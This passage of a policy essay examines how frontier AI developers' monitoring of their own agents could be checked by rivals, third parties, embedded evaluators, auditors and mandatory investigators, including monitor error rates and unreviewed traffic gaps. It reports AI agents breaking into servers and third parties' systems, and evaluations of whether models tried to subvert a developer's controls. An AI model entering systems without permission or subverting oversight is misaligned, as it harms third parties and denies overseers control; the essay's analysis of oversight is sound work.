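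Rivals might not trust alerts from one another's models. Suppose Anthropic's monitor reports that one of OpenAI's agents has broken into a server. OpenAI might suspect Anthropic of exaggerating, while the public might suspect both companies of overlooking each other's failures. If the alert gives a time, a server and an account, OpenAI can check it against its own network logs instead of trusting Anthropic. An alert that an agent's reasoning "looks deceptive" is much harder to check.

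OpenAI could use its own model to check an alert a second time, but two models that share errors can agree on a false alarm. Suppose half of these alerts are real and each model misjudges one run in ten. If the models' errors were independent, the second model's agreement would raise the chance that an alert is real from 50% to 90%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the chance would rise to only 61%, because the second model would wrongly confirm about 60% of the false alerts.

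A track record would be more useful. Each developer could slip staged incidents and harmless but suspicious-looking runs into the traffic that its rival's monitor checks, then publish how many the monitor classified correctly. Until such results exist, an alert from a rival's model is weak grounds for an accusation, though it is a good reason to check the logs.

### A monitor run by a third party or a regulator

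An outside body could run a monitor on a developer's traffic and classify the findings itself. This directly addresses the developer's stake in how findings are classified. It does less about errors the monitor shares with the system it monitors, because the outside body would probably need a frontier model too, and only a few companies make them.

Doing this well would also be expensive. METR used $400,000 of computing on about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. A continuous monitor would have to read far less closely, and people would have to be on duty at night to act on its alerts. Holding traces from several developers would also make the body an attractive target for spies.

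The main weakness of self-monitoring is that the developer controls what reaches the monitor. About 10% of the internal coding traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed for weeks, apparently by accident. An outside monitor could have the same gap without knowing it. To detect the gap, it would need an independent count of the runs, for example from a cloud provider's usage records. A regulator could demand such records by law, whereas a private monitor would have to ask for them.

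### Embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer, ideally with the same access as an employee. In September, Amodei pledged to give evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5.

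The companies dispute parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek the right to approve whole reports. The talks also covered protecting trade secrets by having employees watch the evaluators work and by barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. That restriction would make leaks less likely, but it would also make it harder for one person to compare how two companies handle similar incidents.

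Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Several evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the lab it assesses, a condition Accenture doesn't meet.

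METR, which doesn't have that conflict, also received employee-level access at Anthropic in October for a team of six. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six people can still do useful work if they choose what to examine, for instance by drawing a random sample of alerts that the company dismissed.

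On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised. The evaluators get selected resources based on the needs of each assessment. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

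Apollo's terms for publication seem better than METR's were in the summer. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but it cannot do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer described an alarm that managers had ignored, and no record of it existed, OpenAI could keep the story out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined, and how this limited its conclusions.

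Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, that fear would limit what evaluators working inside the company can learn.

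### Auditors under the White House accord

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, and each company can choose its own evaluator. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, so the accord may add little at companies that already have embedded evaluators. It could matter more at Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (xAI), which also signed.

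Auditors can't certify that a model is safe just by testing it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Auditing a monitoring system is easier. An auditor can measure how much traffic the monitor read, send staged incidents through it, and reclassify a sample of past alerts without seeing the company's labels. A discrepancy, such as ten control incidents where the company recorded two, would require an explanation.

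Occasional audits cost much less than continuous outside monitoring, but they can miss a fault that appears the following week. A bigger worry is that a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one, and no common standard exists that would expose the change.

### Mandatory investigation

Outsiders who need a developer's consent to investigate have a reason to be lenient. METR says that while drafting its report on OpenAI, it knew the report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. It says this affected what it wrote and redacted, though it stands by its conclusions. A law could remove this pressure by requiring an independent investigation after any serious incident. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees.

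Such a body could demand the main model and the training data, both of which METR lacked at OpenAI. The law could require a developer to preserve a copy of the model for investigators to run in isolation. The government would have to pay for specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, and for secure facilities to run a model that has already broken out of one test.

Compulsion could also make staff less helpful. METR praised OpenAI's researchers for answering questions freely. Employees who expect a lawsuit or a fine would probably bring a lawyer and say less, unless the law limited how others could use their answers. And if an investigation begins only when a developer classifies an incident as serious, the developer again has a stake in how it classifies incidents. A simpler trigger would be an agent entering a third party's system without permission.

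No one can investigate an incident until someone notices it. Claude broke into third parties' systems in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find the transcripts until August. Before then, even an investigator with full legal powers would have had no case to open.
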